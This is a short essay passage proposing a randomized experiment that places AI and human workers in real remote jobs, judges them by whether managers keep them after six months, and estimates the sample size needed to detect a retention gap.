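The best evidence would come from putting AI into real jobs. An experimenter could find several hundred remote vacancies at different firms and randomly assign half to AI and half to people. The AI would get the same accounts, documents and manager as a person in that job. After six months, each manager would decide whether to keep the new worker at the normal salary, and the experimenter would add up the time colleagues had spent helping and correcting the worker.

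The experiment needs human recruits for comparison, because some of them won't work out either. If managers would keep 90% of the people and 85% of the AI workers, the experiment would need nearly 700 posts for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should also try the AI again in posts similar to those where it failed, to find out whether it can't do those jobs or is merely unreliable.
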